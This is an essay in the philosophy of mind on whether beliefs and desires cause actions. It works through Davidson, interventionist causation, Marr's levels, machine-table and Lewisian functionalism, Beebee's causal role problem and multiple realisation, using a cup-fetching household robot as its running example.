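# Belief and desire as causes in cognitive and agent architectures

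## Beliefs, desires and levels of explanation

People usually explain what someone did by naming something the person believed and something the person wanted. Philosophers call this practice folk psychology. They call beliefs, desires, intentions and similar states propositional attitudes, because each is directed at a proposition, something that could be true or false. If one person believes that it will rain and another hopes that it will, they have different attitudes to the same proposition. Most philosophers now think that such explanations name causes, but some deny it, and a few doubt that beliefs and desires exist. Those who accept that beliefs and desires are causes still disagree about where to look for them. Candidates include the physical make-up of a brain or machine and the functional level, which describes a system by what its parts do for one another, whatever they are made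 of.

Suppose the owner of a household robot asks it for a cup. The robot goes from the living room to the kitchen because it believes the cup is there and wants to fetch it. This is an instance of the generalisation, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*, that anyone who wants some outcome and thinks a certain action would achieve it will take that action. The generalisation has many exceptions (the robot may want a recharge more, or the hall door may be shut), but it covers a great many cases.

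The robot's belief and desire play different roles, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes in terms of "direction of fit". A belief ought to match the world, so if the cup is really in the study, the robot's belief is false and needs correcting. But if the robot has no cup, its desire is unsatisfied, and the world has to change to satisfy it.

Describing a robot as having beliefs and desires does not show that it has them. The robot certainly has a map in memory with an entry for the cup. On one influential view, whether that entry counts as a belief depends on its functional role, meaning the pattern of inputs, other inner states and outputs to which it is causally connected. The question throughout is about belief and desire, not consciousness, and many attitudes are not conscious, such as a belief one has held for years and is not thinking about.

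### Davidson's "because"

For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers, influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Anscombe, held that reasons are not causes. On their view, to give someone's reason is to make sense of the action or to justify it. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, gives Donald Davidson most of the credit for overturning that consensus. He did so in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", later collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001).

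Davidson starts from what he calls a primary reason, which combines a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind with a belief that this action is of that kind. A man flips a switch, turns on the light and alerts a prowler. These are three descriptions of one action. His desire to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, because he did not know he was alerting anyone.

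So far this is only a claim about which attitudes fit which actions, and those who deny that reasons are causes could accept it. Davidson's crucial next point is that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not for that reason.

A belief and a desire can make an action reasonable without being the reason the agent did it. Suppose the robot wants the cup and believes it is in the kitchen, and also wants to charge and believes its dock is there. Either pair would make the trip reasonable. If the robot went only because its battery was low, it had both reasons but acted on only one, and the contents of the two pairs don't show which. Davidson says the missing element is that "the agent performed the action because he had the reason", and he takes that "because" to be causal. In his own example, someone poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to get him out of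 the way, and may be mistaken about which motive prompted the act. Such a mistake is possible only if being the reason for an action takes more than making it reasonable.

Speaks (2004), in notes on Davidson's paper, observes that the main argument for treating reasons as causes is that there is no real alternative. Davidson does examine the alternatives proposed at the time. A. I. Melden had suggested explaining why a driver raises his arm by describing the circumstances. The driver is nearing a turn, knows he ought to signal, and knows that raising an arm is how to do it. Davidson replies that these facts give the driver a reason to raise his arm but leave open whether he raised it for that reason.

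Still, an argument from the lack of rivals depends on how thoroughly we have looked for them. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, thinks that Carl Ginet, George Wilson and Scott Sehon have since met Davidson's challenge without appealing to causes. He instead defends the causal view by arguing that people often do what they have reason to do, which would be an enormous coincidence if reasons had no causal connection with actions. This seems right, but the connection could be a common cause, without the reasons causing the actions. For example, the robot's camera might write the map entry and also, by a separate route, steer the wheels. The robot would then reliably go where its "belief" puts the cup, even though the belief had no part in steering it.

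Davidson also answers the objection that causes require laws, whereas nobody has strict laws linking reasons to actions. He replies that a causal claim requires some law to cover the case, but that law may describe the events in different terms. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of one newspaper causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of another, nobody would look for a law linking page 5 to page 13. In the robot's case, the covering law might be stated only in terms of voltages.

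Davidson himself later pointed out, however, that a belief and a desire can cause a movement without making it intentional. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This belief and desire unnerve him so much that his grip loosens, but he does not loosen it intentionally. For an action to be intentional, the attitudes have to cause it "in the right way", and it has proved hard to say what that means.

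### Prediction, truth and causation

Someone who says that the robot believes the cup is in the kitchen can be asked for three different things, and arguments about machines often slide from one to another. Does the attribution help to predict what the robot will do? Is it true, that is, does the robot have such a belief? And does the state it names cause the behaviour? (The truth of the attribution is a separate matter from the truth of the belief. If the cup is in the study, it can be perfectly true that the robot believes, falsely, that the cup is in the kitchen.)

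Prediction is the easiest thing to get from attributing beliefs and desires to a system. Suppose a machine runs on a timer, visits the kitchen every hour and grips any cup-shaped thing it finds there. An onlooker who assumes that it wants cups and believes they are in the kitchen will predict its behaviour well, at least until the cups move. Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting the intentional stance, and there is serious dispute about whether having a belief is anything more than being predictable in this way. But the machine has no record of where any cup is, so on most views the attribution is false, however well it predicts the machine's behaviour.

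An attribution can also be true when the state it names has no effect on behavior. In the example of the two reasons for going to the kitchen, the robot did want the cup, but that desire played no part in the trip. A more extreme case would be a map entry that no other program in the robot ever reads. Many philosophers would refuse to call such an entry a belief because it never does anything. On their view, whether the attribution is true depends partly on what the entry causes.

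Beliefs and desires can cause an action without making it easy to predict. Davidson notes that what later looks like the reason for an action was often one consideration among many at the time. Predicting the action would require knowing how strong each consideration was.

### Changing one belief and nothing else

One can test whether the map entry steers the robot by changing the entry and watching what the robot does. This test relies on the old and fairly intuitive idea that causes are handles for manipulating their effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, one well-known version of the theory rested on free human action, which seems an inadequate basis. More recent versions, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward, use interventions. In its basic form, an intervention is a change to one variable alone,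 made to see what else changes as a result.

To test whether the robot's memory entry for the cup's location affects its path, an engineer pauses the robot in the living room and changes the entry from "kitchen" to "study". The cup stays in the kitchen, and the goal, battery, camera and wheels stay as they were. If the robot then heads for the study, the entry affects its path. If it still heads for the kitchen, something else is steering it, perhaps the direct link from camera to wheels. Moving the cup itself would be a poorer test, because that could change both the camera image and the entry, and either could change the path.

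The engineer can also intervene on the desire. If she deletes the goal of fetching the cup, the robot stays where it is, and changing the cup's stored location makes no difference. The belief affects the path only when the robot also has a relevant desire, as one would expect if Davidson's belief-desire pair is what causes the action. A single failed intervention on a belief is therefore weak evidence that the belief has no causal role, since the robot may have lacked a relevant goal at the time.

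The experiment is much harder to do cleanly with people. Telling a guest that the cup is in the study changes her belief about the cup, but also her beliefs about what her host just said and perhaps about what the host wants her to do.

After an intervention shows that a state matters, we can still ask which of its properties matter. A property is causally relevant to an effect when the effect occurs because the cause has that property. The encyclopedia's entry on mental causation gives the example of someone who steps on a slippery, yellow banana peel and falls. The person would not have fallen if the peel had not been slippery, but would still have fallen if it had been another colour. The peel's slipperiness is therefore causally relevant to the fall, and its yellowness is not.

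According to the same entry, asking whether the effect would have been missing without the property is too weak a test of relevance. Suppose a fire gives off heat and smoke, and a nearby piece of wax melts. Since the heat and smoke come together, it may well be true that the wax would not have melted without the smoke, even though the smoke did nothing to it. An intervention can separate the two. If the smoke is blown away but the heat remains, the wax still melts.

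The robot's memory entry is a harder case than the fire because it has both an electrical pattern and a meaning, "the cup is in the kitchen". When the engineer rewrites the entry, both change at once. The experiment therefore shows that the entry affects what the robot does, but not whether its meaning has any effect apart from the electrical pattern. Much of the philosophical difficulty about mental causation starts with this problem.

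### Marr's three levels on the robot

The same machine can be described at different levels, in terms of voltages or in terms of beliefs. The vision scientist David Marr set out the best-known scheme of levels in *Vision* (1982), and illustrated it with a supermarket cash register.

The computational level covers what a device computes and why. The register adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item for a refund cancels its price. Marr points out that these conditions define addition. The robot computes a route from a goal, its position and whatever information it has about where things are. It computes this because the route should end where the wanted thing is and should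 not run through walls.

At the level of algorithm and representation, we describe how the robot finds the cup. It might store the house as a grid of squares, record the cup as a pair of coordinates, and search outwards from its own square until it reaches the cup's. Or it could store a list of rooms and the doors between them. Any representation makes some information easy to use and the rest harder to get at. Marr illustrates this with numerals. A power of ten is easy to recognise in decimal notation, and a power of two in binary. Similarly, a grid makes distances easy to read off, while a list of rooms makes it easy to see which doors to go through.

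The hardware level of description concerns the physical device. The same algorithm can run in very different materials. A child who adds on paper, carrying digits, may be following the same procedure as a cash register's transistors, and Marr mentions a computer that plays noughts and crosses and is built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set.

The three levels constrain one another only loosely. In a later chapter, Marr asks whether they are really independent and answers "Not really", because the algorithm depends on the hardware as well as on the task. A brain, for example, has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, which suits it to doing many things in parallel. Marr and Poggio's earlier *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* had four levels, separating the choice of mechanisms from the hardware. Tomaso Poggio recalls that their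 discussions began from a scheme with behaviour at the top, which Marr insisted on replacing with computation. A computational account has to explain what problem the robot solves by going to the kitchen, whereas a record of behaviour would show only that it goes there.

Where does the functional level fit? Mostly in the middle. The computational level fixes which inputs go with which outputs, and two robots could agree on that while having nothing similar inside. One might look up a stored location, the other might use an enormous table that pairs every possible history of camera images with a wheel command. A functional description has to distinguish them, since it concerns what the inner parts do for one another. It leaves out what the parts are made of, which is the business of the hardware level. (It can also be coarser than a full algorithm: "a store of locations that the route planner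 reads" is already a functional description, and it leaves open whether the planner uses a grid or a list of rooms.)

Cooper and Peebles (2015), in *Beyond Single-Level Accounts*, argue that explanations of thinking need this middle level. They cite in support an experiment in which people learned to diagnose imaginary patients by asking about one symptom at a time. Three quite different models (one Bayesian, one associative, one hypothesis-testing) all reproduced the main features of people's behaviour once each included suitable extra assumptions, for example about memory decay or bias, so the behaviour alone did not show which process people were using.

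It is less clear at which level belief and desire belong. If they are inner parts, like the map entry, they belong at the middle level. But one can also describe a system purely by its knowledge and goals, as Allen Newell did with his "knowledge level", which is nearer the top. A belief described this way might not correspond to any single part that one could rewrite.

### Theories of minds and designs for agents

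Researchers have specified whole systems at this middle level for two different purposes. A cognitive architecture is a theory, usually written as a program, of the fixed memories, processes and control that a mind uses in every task. Soar and ACT-R are the most familiar examples. An agent architecture is the fixed memories, processes and control of an artificial agent, and does not imply that humans work the same way.

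Psychologists and engineers can judge the same feature of an architecture differently. In ACT-R, how long a memory takes to retrieve depends on how active it is. For a psychologist, that delay is part of the theory and can be tested against human response times. Someone building a robot to fetch cups would want faster retrieval. *Simulating Human Cognition* (2026), despite its title, describes a design for artificial agents, in which cognitive modules are meant to be swapped according to measured performance. A theorist of the human mind cannot replace a memory module just because another is faster, since the theory has to describe the memory people have.

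This affects what we can learn about belief and desire from each kind of system. If the robot finds the kitchen by reading a stored location and a stored goal, states roughly like beliefs and desires can steer a machine, and its builder can prove it by intervening on them. This is not evidence that people work the same way. To learn how people work, we need a cognitive architecture that fits the human data, including response times and what goes wrong after brain damage.

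The parts lists of cognitive architectures and language agents can still look very similar. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) matches the parts of the Common Model of Cognition, an architecture in the same tradition as Soar and ACT-R, to those of a typical language agent (a language model run in a loop with memory, tools and control code). Long-term memory corresponds to the agent's memory, perception and movement to its tools, and goal selection to its planning. But a shared label is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) point out that "memory" in a modern agent may mean a saved checkpoint, a log of events, a searchable store or a library of skills, and that these differ in what triggers them and what they change. They look to ten older architectures for ways of controlling an agent, whether or not human minds work that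 way. The ten include Soar and ACT-R, but also BDI, a design for agents with explicit stores of beliefs, desires and intentions. Calling a system a "cognitive architecture" therefore doesn't by itself show whether it is meant as a claim about human minds.

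## How a functional role defines a belief or a desire

If the robot's map entry counts as a belief because of its functional role, we need to define that role, which is hard to do without circularity. A desire's effect on behaviour depends on the robot's beliefs, and vice versa. A robot that wants the cup but wrongly believes it is in the study will go to the study. This is a problem for behaviourists, who define mental states by what a creature does in given circumstances and might equate wanting the cup with a disposition to go where the cup is. Crane (1992), in *Mental Causation and Mental Reality*, cites a pair of definitions by Robert Stalnaker, each of which relies on the other. Someone who desires a thing is disposed to do what would bring it about if her beliefs were true. Someone who believes a thing is disposed to do what would satisfy her desires if that belief, along with her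 others, were true.

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its functional role. The role of a belief involves desires, and vice versa, so defining either by its role risks circularity. Functionalists have tried to avoid this with machine tables and, more successfully, with a logical device that David Lewis adapted from Frank Ramsey.

### Machine tables

In *The nature of mental states* (first published in 1967), Putnam (1975) proposed that pain is a functional state of a whole organism, and he used machine tables to explain this. A machine table gives a machine's output and next state for every combination of inner state and input. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, illustrates this with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents.

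| Input | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel (5 cents) | No output; go to S2 | Coke; go to S1 |
| Dime (10 cents) | Coke; stay in S1 | Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

The table leaves open what S1 and S2 consist of. It defines S1 only as the state in which a nickel switches the machine to S2 without producing anything, and a dime produces a Coke and leaves the machine in S1. Very crudely, one could call S1 "wanting a dime" and S2 "wanting a nickel". Nobody thinks a Coke machine wants anything, but Putnam thought a vastly larger table, with probabilities in place of fixed transitions, could describe an organism that does. He thought any organism capable of pain would need something like a preference function and some way of learning from experience, which roughly correspond to desire and belief.

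Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, argue that beliefs and desires cannot be states in such a table. One of their reasons is that a machine is in only one of its table's states at a time. Putnam calls this state the machine's "Total State". But the robot believes at the same time that the cup is in the kitchen and that the hall door is open, while also wanting to recharge, and its route may depend on all three.

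If each total state stands for a whole combination of beliefs, a robot with twenty independent yes-or-no beliefs needs a table of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, states. The belief that the cup is in the kitchen is then something 524,288 of these states have in common, rather than a state of its own. Block and Fodor suggest modelling an organism as several automata that run side by side and exchange messages. A known procedure turns any such set into a single equivalent automaton, but that automaton no longer has separate states for separate beliefs.

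Some difficulties remain even if the automata run in parallel. A table lists finitely many states, but a person with enough memory could seemingly have endlessly many beliefs (that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 2 = 4, and so on). Also, someone who believes that the cup is in the kitchen and the door is open thereby believes that the cup is in the kitchen, but no state in a table is part of another.

Table states are also too fine-grained. Block and Fodor imagine two people who differ only in that one usually says "damn" on stubbing a toe and the other "darn". If pain is a machine table state, they have different kinds of pain. Two states also count as different if they lead to different states, so if every state can eventually lead to every other, two machines that differ in even one state have no states in common.

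These arguments do not refute functionalism in general. Block and Fodor allow that a belief might be a "computational state", which is anything that can be characterised in terms of a machine's inputs, outputs and table states. The feature that those 524,288 total states share would be an example. But saying that a belief is some feature or other of a machine table does not yet define it.

### Lewis's method applied to the robot

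Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, offers a way to define many mental states together, and a system can be in several of them at once. One begins with a psychological theory, a set of generalisations that link inputs, mental states and outputs. Four will do for the robot:

1. When light from a cup in the kitchen reaches its camera, the robot sees the cup there.
2. When it sees the cup in the kitchen, it comes to believe that the cup is in the kitchen.
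3. When the sound "cup, please" reaches its microphone, it comes to want to fetch the cup.
4. When it believes that the cup is in the kitchen and wants to fetch it, its wheels carry it to the kitchen.

(The third mentions a sound and not a request, because a request is something a person makes with an intention. Mental words must stay out of the inputs and outputs, or the circle comes back.)

The next step is to replace the mental expressions with variables: x₁ for seeing the cup, x₂ for the belief and x₃ for the desire. The words for inputs and outputs stay as they are. Finally, one puts "there is" (∃) in front, once for each variable:

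∃x₁ ∃x₂ ∃x₃ [(light from a cup in the kitchen causes x₁) & (x₁ causes x₂) & ("cup, please" causes x₃) & (x₂ and x₃ together cause movement to the kitchen)]

In words, there are three states such that light from a cup in the kitchen causes the first, the first causes the second, the sound "cup, please" causes the third, and the second and third together cause movement to the kitchen. This is the theory's Ramsey sentence. If T(x₁, x₂, x₃) is short for everything in the square brackets, the definition of the belief is:

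The robot believes that the cup is in the kitchen if and only if ∃x₁ ∃x₂ ∃x₃ [T(x₁, x₂, x₃) & the robot is in x₂].

For the desire, the last clause becomes "the robot is in x₃". Neither definition has a mental word on its right-hand side, so neither is circular any longer. Belief and desire still depend on each other, because each definition mentions both places. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, quotes David Armstrong's remark that such concepts "must be introduced together or not at all".

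The fourth generalisation, the closest to Davidson's belief-desire pair, doesn't distinguish the belief from the desire, because swapping x₂ and x₃ doesn't affect whether it is true. In this small theory, the belief and the desire differ only in how they arise, the belief from seeing the cup and the desire from a sound. A better theory would also cover how they end. Seeing an empty kitchen shelf ought to remove the belief, and handing over the cup ought to remove the desire.

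Four generalisations are far too few, however. A device would satisfy the formula if its light sensor closed one relay, which closed a second, its microphone closed a third, and its motor ran when the second and third were both closed. Nobody would credit this device with a belief. Block makes the same point about pain, with a machine that has artificial skin, a brow and a recorded "ouch". Functionalists answer that the full theory would contain much more, such as how the belief about the cup combines with other beliefs and with desires unrelated to cups, and that three relays could not fill all of those roles.

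Even the full theory would cover only what happens inside the system and at its inputs and outputs. If an engineer copies the robot's memory into a new robot, the new robot has states with the same roles, but it doesn't remember seeing the cup, because it never saw it. Block therefore restricts functionalism to "narrow" mental states, roughly those that depend only on what is inside the person. Lewis's method also doesn't require the system to be a computer, and Piccinini stresses in *The Mind as Neural Software?* that one can accept functionalism without thinking that minds compute.

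### Everyday or scientific psychology

Commonsense functionalists, such as Lewis and Armstrong, take the full theory from folk psychology, while psychofunctionalists, among whom Block counts Putnam and Fodor, take it from scientific psychology. Commonsense functionalists must describe inputs and outputs in terms of things anyone could observe, such as a cup in view or a moving arm, while psychofunctionalists can use signals in sensory and motor nerves.

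This choice affects which machines have beliefs. Suppose that engineers improve the robot until everything in folk psychology is true of it. It learns where things are by looking and by being told, draws conclusions, changes its mind and weighs one desire against another. But it retrieves every stored location in the same few microseconds. The robot believes that the cup is in the kitchen by the commonsense standard, though whether it does by the scientific standard depends on what the theory includes. It has no beliefs if having a belief requires the delays that ACT-R assigns to human memory. It also has none, however its memory works, if the theory describes inputs as nerve signals, because its input comes from a camera.

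Block calls a theory "liberal" if it attributes minds to things that lack them, and "chauvinist" if it denies minds to things that have them. He thinks every version of functionalism is one or the other. His best-known example of liberalism is an artificial body that the people of China control by radio. Each of a billion people follows one simple instruction, such as sending a certain signal when a certain letter is displayed and a certain input arrives. The system could have the same functional organisation as a human being for an hour.

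Block mainly doubts whether this system would feel anything, and this doubt may not extend to belief. One could hold that the system believes there is a cup in front of it but does not experience the cup. Block adds that a system built to match us only by commonsense standards need not fit the scientific psychology that is true of us. A psychofunctionalist can therefore deny that the system has a mind, but requiring a match with our scientific psychology might also rule out a Martian whose memory works differently from ours.

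A sufficiently general scientific theory might avoid this. Putnam hoped for psychological laws that hold across species, and such laws would presumably not cover human retrieval times. The robot might then qualify by both standards. But we would need a better reason for leaving the retrieval times out than that the robot would otherwise fail. Both views require inner states with the right connections, so a robot that ran entirely from a giant lookup table would presumably have no beliefs on either view.

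### The role or its realizer

Lewis's formula leaves open what the belief is. When the robot believes that the cup is in the kitchen, some state fills the place of x₂, perhaps a pattern of charge in a memory chip. On the role view, the belief is the property of being in some state or other that fills this place. On the realizer view, the belief is that state itself, here the pattern of charge.

Suppose a second robot stores the cup's location magnetically. The two robots share a belief according to the role view, but according to the realizer view they are in different states that get the same name by filling the same role. Lewis took the realizer view, and dealt with differences in physical make-up by relativising mental states to populations. Human pain is whatever state fills the pain role in humans, and a different state may fill it in Martians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's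 *David Lewis* notes that he called this an identity theory, although it led to what philosophers now call analytic, or commonsense, functionalism.

### Dormitive virtue

In a play by Molière, a would-be doctor says opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to put people to sleep. If believing that the cup is in the kitchen is just being in a state that, given the right desire, tends to send the robot to the kitchen, then explaining the trip by the belief looks no better. This would be awkward for functionalists, who offered their view as an improvement on behaviourism partly because it makes mental states real causes. One advantage Putnam claimed for his theory was that the functional state "actually explains" pain behaviour and is not merely correlated with it.

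Block (1990), in *Can the mind change the world?*, raises the objection against the role view. Something has a functional property when it has other properties that stand in the right causal relations. When these other properties produce an output, "it is the non-functional properties that are standardly the causally relevant ones". In Crane's example of a mousetrap, the spring kills the mouse, and the device's being a mousetrap seems to add nothing to what the spring does.

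Crane does not accept the general conclusion, because whether a property counts as functional can depend on the vocabulary we choose. Potential energy is defined functionally in Newton's formulation of mechanics, but in the later formulations of Lagrange and Hamilton it is basic and gravitational force is functional. What a property can do should not depend on which formulation we use. It is fair to ask for a clearer account of what makes a property functional, but functionalists can't rely heavily on this argument, because they hold that a belief is functional by nature and not merely when described in certain terms.

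Beebee (2017), in *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists*, develops the objection into what she calls the Causal Role Problem. She starts from the plausible idea that a property is causally relevant to an effect if the effect depends on it. For example, when someone slips on a banana peel and falls, the fall depends on the peel's slipperiness but not on its colour.

As with the smoke and the melting wax, though, this sort of dependence can mislead. Jagbir smiles at Jake, and he smiles back. Jagbir also has the property of smiling-or-climbing-Everest. If she had lacked it, she would not have been smiling, and Jake would not have smiled back, yet surely that property did not make him smile. Beebee thinks the same is true of properties defined by their causes and effects. Suppose a "letter-maker" is anything in a state that her presence at the computer typically helps to cause and that typically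 makes a letter appear on her screen. Her cat Fang, who is standing on the "k" key while looking for affection, is a letter-maker. If he had not been one, no "k" would have appeared. But his paw on the key explains the "k", and adding "being a letter-maker" as a further relevant property counts the same cause twice.

For a functionalist, being in pain or believing something is a property of this general kind. Beebee concludes that functionalism leads to epiphenomenalism about mental properties, the view that they have no effects. Interventions would not settle the matter, because intervening on whether Jagbir is smiling-or-climbing-Everest would nearly always have the same results as intervening on whether she is smiling. Similarly, rewriting the robot's memory entry cannot show that filling the role of a belief is what makes the entry matter. This problem differs from Jaegwon Kim's exclusion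 argument, according to which physical causes already produce every effect that mental ones might. Beebee thinks that argument can probably be answered.

### How functionalists can reply

On the realizer view, the belief is whatever fills the role, which in the robot is a pattern of charge. That pattern certainly helps to turn the wheels, so the belief does too. Beebee answers that something else could have filled the role, so we can still ask whether the pattern steers the robot because it is that pattern or because it fills the role of a belief. The first answer seems right. Lewis likewise held that pain events exist and have effects, but that being pain is only an accidental feature of them. This is enough for Davidson's purposes, since he needed the belief to cause the action, and it does. It is not enough for anyone who wants the state to steer the robot because it is a belief.

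Another reply is that opium's dormitive virtue has a single effect, whereas a belief has many. Philip Pettit argues that a functional state requires several conditions to hold, so citing the state connects the effect we want to explain with the other conditions. This is plausible for the robot. If it went to the kitchen because it believed the cup was there, it would probably also have answered "kitchen" if asked where the cup was, and it would have gone elsewhere if it had seen someone move the cup to the study. Neither follows from the mere fact that it went to the kitchen, so the explanation isn't empty.

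Beebee agrees that functional states differ from dormitive virtue in that they only typically have their effects, so being in one does not guarantee any particular behaviour. She thinks this may answer a related objection from Richard Rupert, that a state cannot cause what its definition guarantees. But she denies that it solves the Causal Role Problem, since being a letter-maker doesn't guarantee a "k" either; Fang could have trodden on the key without producing one. Her example is not ideal, because being a letter-maker involves only one kind of effect and tells us almost nothing else about the cat. Still, a longer list of effects would make the property more informative without obviously making it more causally relevant.

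In a 2008 paper that Beebee discusses, Louise Antony argues that a mental word picks out the same property as a very long list of physical alternatives (this pattern of charge, or that magnetic pattern, or some state of a brain). We may pick the property out by its effects, but they do not define it. Antony distinguishes such a property from an arbitrary one like smiling-or-climbing-Everest by looking at how we use the words. "Pain" is an established term that supports correct predictions and robust generalisations, and she thinks the best explanation is that the property it names figures in laws.

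Beebee replies that "hallucinogen" and "fatal" are also established terms that support robust generalisations. Fatal accidents, for example, always lead to death. If being fatal were therefore causally relevant to death, we would be counting causes twice again. Beebee holds that it isn't causally relevant, so a word's success in prediction does not show that it names a causally relevant property. The generalisation about fatal accidents is so reliable only because we call accidents "fatal" when they kill.

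This is convincing about effects that the definition mentions, but less so about others. Imagine researchers discovered that robots of many different makes, once they believe a cup is in the kitchen, are slow to notice a second cup in the study. Nothing in the definition of the belief would make that true, so it would not be reliable in the way that "fatal accidents cause death" is reliable. Beebee could still credit the physical states inside each robot, but she would owe some explanation of why such different states agree. (Psychofunctionalists would gain less from the discovery, since they might have to write it into the definition.)

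Beebee also doubts that epiphenomenalism of this kind would be so bad. When we explain someone's grimace and cry of "ouch" by pain, we rule out that he was acting in a play or hoping for sympathy. Likewise, explaining the robot's trip by its belief rules out an hourly timer or a direct link from camera to wheels. The event of its having the belief still has effects, even if being a belief is not what gives it those effects.

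Mental descriptions would also remain useful for controlling behaviour. In Beebee's example, Sally is getting ready too slowly because she thinks her train leaves in half an hour, when it leaves in twenty minutes. Nobody can adjust the relevant neurons directly, but someone can point at the clock. The robot's engineer can rewrite the pattern of charge directly, but to find the right one among the millions in the chip, she needs to know which one fills the role of the belief.

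## Functional organisation compared with physical make-up

An engineer who knew the charge on every component of the robot could in principle predict that its wheels would take it to the kitchen, without mentioning a cup or a belief. Reductionists think that physics could likewise explain whatever psychology can. Their opponents mostly agree that the robot's inner physical state, perhaps together with its surroundings, determines what it believes. But they deny that the physical explanation is always as good, and their best-known example is a peg and two holes.

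### Putnam's peg

Putnam's *Philosophy and our mental life* (1975) defends what he calls the autonomy of our mental life. He asks us to imagine a board with two holes, a square one an inch on each side and a round one an inch across. A rigid cubical peg with 15/16-inch edges goes through the square hole but not the round one. Putnam explains this using only the sizes and shapes involved and the rigidity of the peg and board. The peg's faces are slightly narrower than the square hole, but the diagonal of a face is about 1.33 inches, too long for the round hole. Putnam thinks a description of every particle in the peg and board would hide the relevant facts among many irrelevant ones. It would also apply only to this peg, whereas the geometrical explanation applies to any rigid peg of the same size and shape.

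Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, replies that an explanation may give more detail than we wanted and still explain what we asked about. The peg's particles affect where it goes, whereas its colour does not, so "It went through because it was green" is no explanation. Similarly, if different cigarettes contain different carcinogens, chemists who identify the one in a particular brand have still helped to explain why its smokers get cancer.

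The peg would have behaved the same way with different particles or a different colour, as long as its size and shape stayed the same. A defender of Putnam could take this to suggest that neither the particles nor the colour matters. But to show that the shape matters and the particles don't, we would also have to ask what would have happened with a different shape and exactly the same particles in the same arrangement, which Sober notes is impossible. The robot's memory entry raises the same problem, because nobody can change what it records without changing its charges.

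Putnam accepted that the particle story is an explanation, but called it a "terrible" one. He thought that more general explanations are objectively better because they reveal laws, which scientists look for. Sober answers that scientists also look for laws about particular physical make-ups, so their interest in laws is no reason to prefer either level. Sober seems right if we only want to explain one trip by one robot. But the robot's owner might want to know what would happen if she replaced its memory chip with a magnetic one holding the same map. She could work this out from the explanation by belief and desire, but not from the explanation by charges.

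Haug, in *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details*, thinks Putnam's argument doesn't need to appeal to generality. If someone shouts the word "shatter" and a wine glass breaks, the pitch and loudness explain the breakage. An explanation that also mentioned the word's meaning would be worse, because the meaning was irrelevant. Haug applies this standard to Putnam's square peg. Its squareness can vary only in side length, and its rigidity in only one further way. A description of its microphysics also has to specify the kind of particles, the bonds and their angles, and the peg's entropy. Haug holds that these details would be irrelevant to whether the peg fits even if only one material could form a rigid peg.

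Haug argues that we could know a peg's material makes no difference to whether it fits, even if we had only seen pegs of one material, because people can discover and confirm which pegs fit which holes without knowing anything about the underlying physics. This shows that we can do without the physical details, which is not quite the same as showing that they make no difference.

### Fodor on the special sciences

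Jerry Fodor's 1974 paper "Special Sciences" extends the argument to every science except basic physics. Suppose psychology contains a law of this form:

If P, then Q.

Here P might be believing that the cup is in the kitchen and wanting to fetch it, and Q might be going to the kitchen. Physics has a separate law for each kind of system:

If A₁, then B₁; if A₂, then B₂; … if Aₙ, then Bₙ.

In one robot, A₁ is a pattern of charge and B₁ is the turning of two wheels. In another, A₂ is a magnetic pattern and B₂ is the movement of four legs. Anything in state A₁ or A₂ is thereby in state P, but we can't tell which of the two a robot is in just from knowing that it is in P. This is multiple realisation, in which different physical states fill the same functional role in different systems.

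Fodor thought that reducing the psychological law to physics would require a physical kind corresponding to P. The only candidate is the disjunction "A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ", and he denied that this is a natural kind, meaning a kind that figures in laws. Polger and Shapiro's *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* quotes his claim that special sciences exist "because of the way the world is put together", and not because of our limited knowledge of it. Putnam had already used multiple realisation against the theory that each type of mental state is identical with a type of brain state. Identity is one-to-one, so it cannot hold between one type of mental state and many types of realiser.

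The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* notes that the argument can also be used against functionalists. A robot that stores the house as a grid and one that stores it as a list of rooms differ in functional organisation as well as in hardware. If both still believe that the cup is in the kitchen, that belief is not identical with either robot's detailed organisation. Functionalists then have to define the belief by something coarser that both robots share.

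### Kim and the example of jade

Jaegwon Kim accepts that mental states might have many physical realizers, but he thinks this counts against psychology being a single science. He compares such states with jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose every piece of jade tested so far was green, but every piece was jadeite. The tests would give no evidence about the colour of nephrite, so they would not support a law that all jade is green.

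According to Kim, a mental state has whatever powers its physical realizer has on that occasion. If its realizers are alike enough to support laws, then presumably they share some physical feature, and the laws could mention that feature instead of the mental state. If the realizers are as different as jadeite and nephrite, we have no reason to expect them to behave alike, and what we learn about belief in humans may not carry over to octopuses or robots. Psychology then breaks up into separate sciences of human minds, octopus minds and each design of robot. Kim is happy with this result, since each science could be reduced to the physics of its own systems. He and David Lewis had both suggested such species-by-species reductions decades ago.

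Fodor replied in a 1997 paper, roughly, that we find out by looking whether a kind supports generalisations. Generalisations about jade do not carry over from one of its two minerals to the other, but psychological generalisations apparently do carry over between physically different creatures. He admitted that he could not say why this is so.

Robots with physically different memories can all hold a map entry, at least partly because manufacturers discard any memory that fails to hold what is written to it. But this explains only the similarities that manufacturers select for. If robots of many makes were all slow to notice a second cup in the study, quality checks would not explain it, and Kim could fairly ask what physical feature they had in common.

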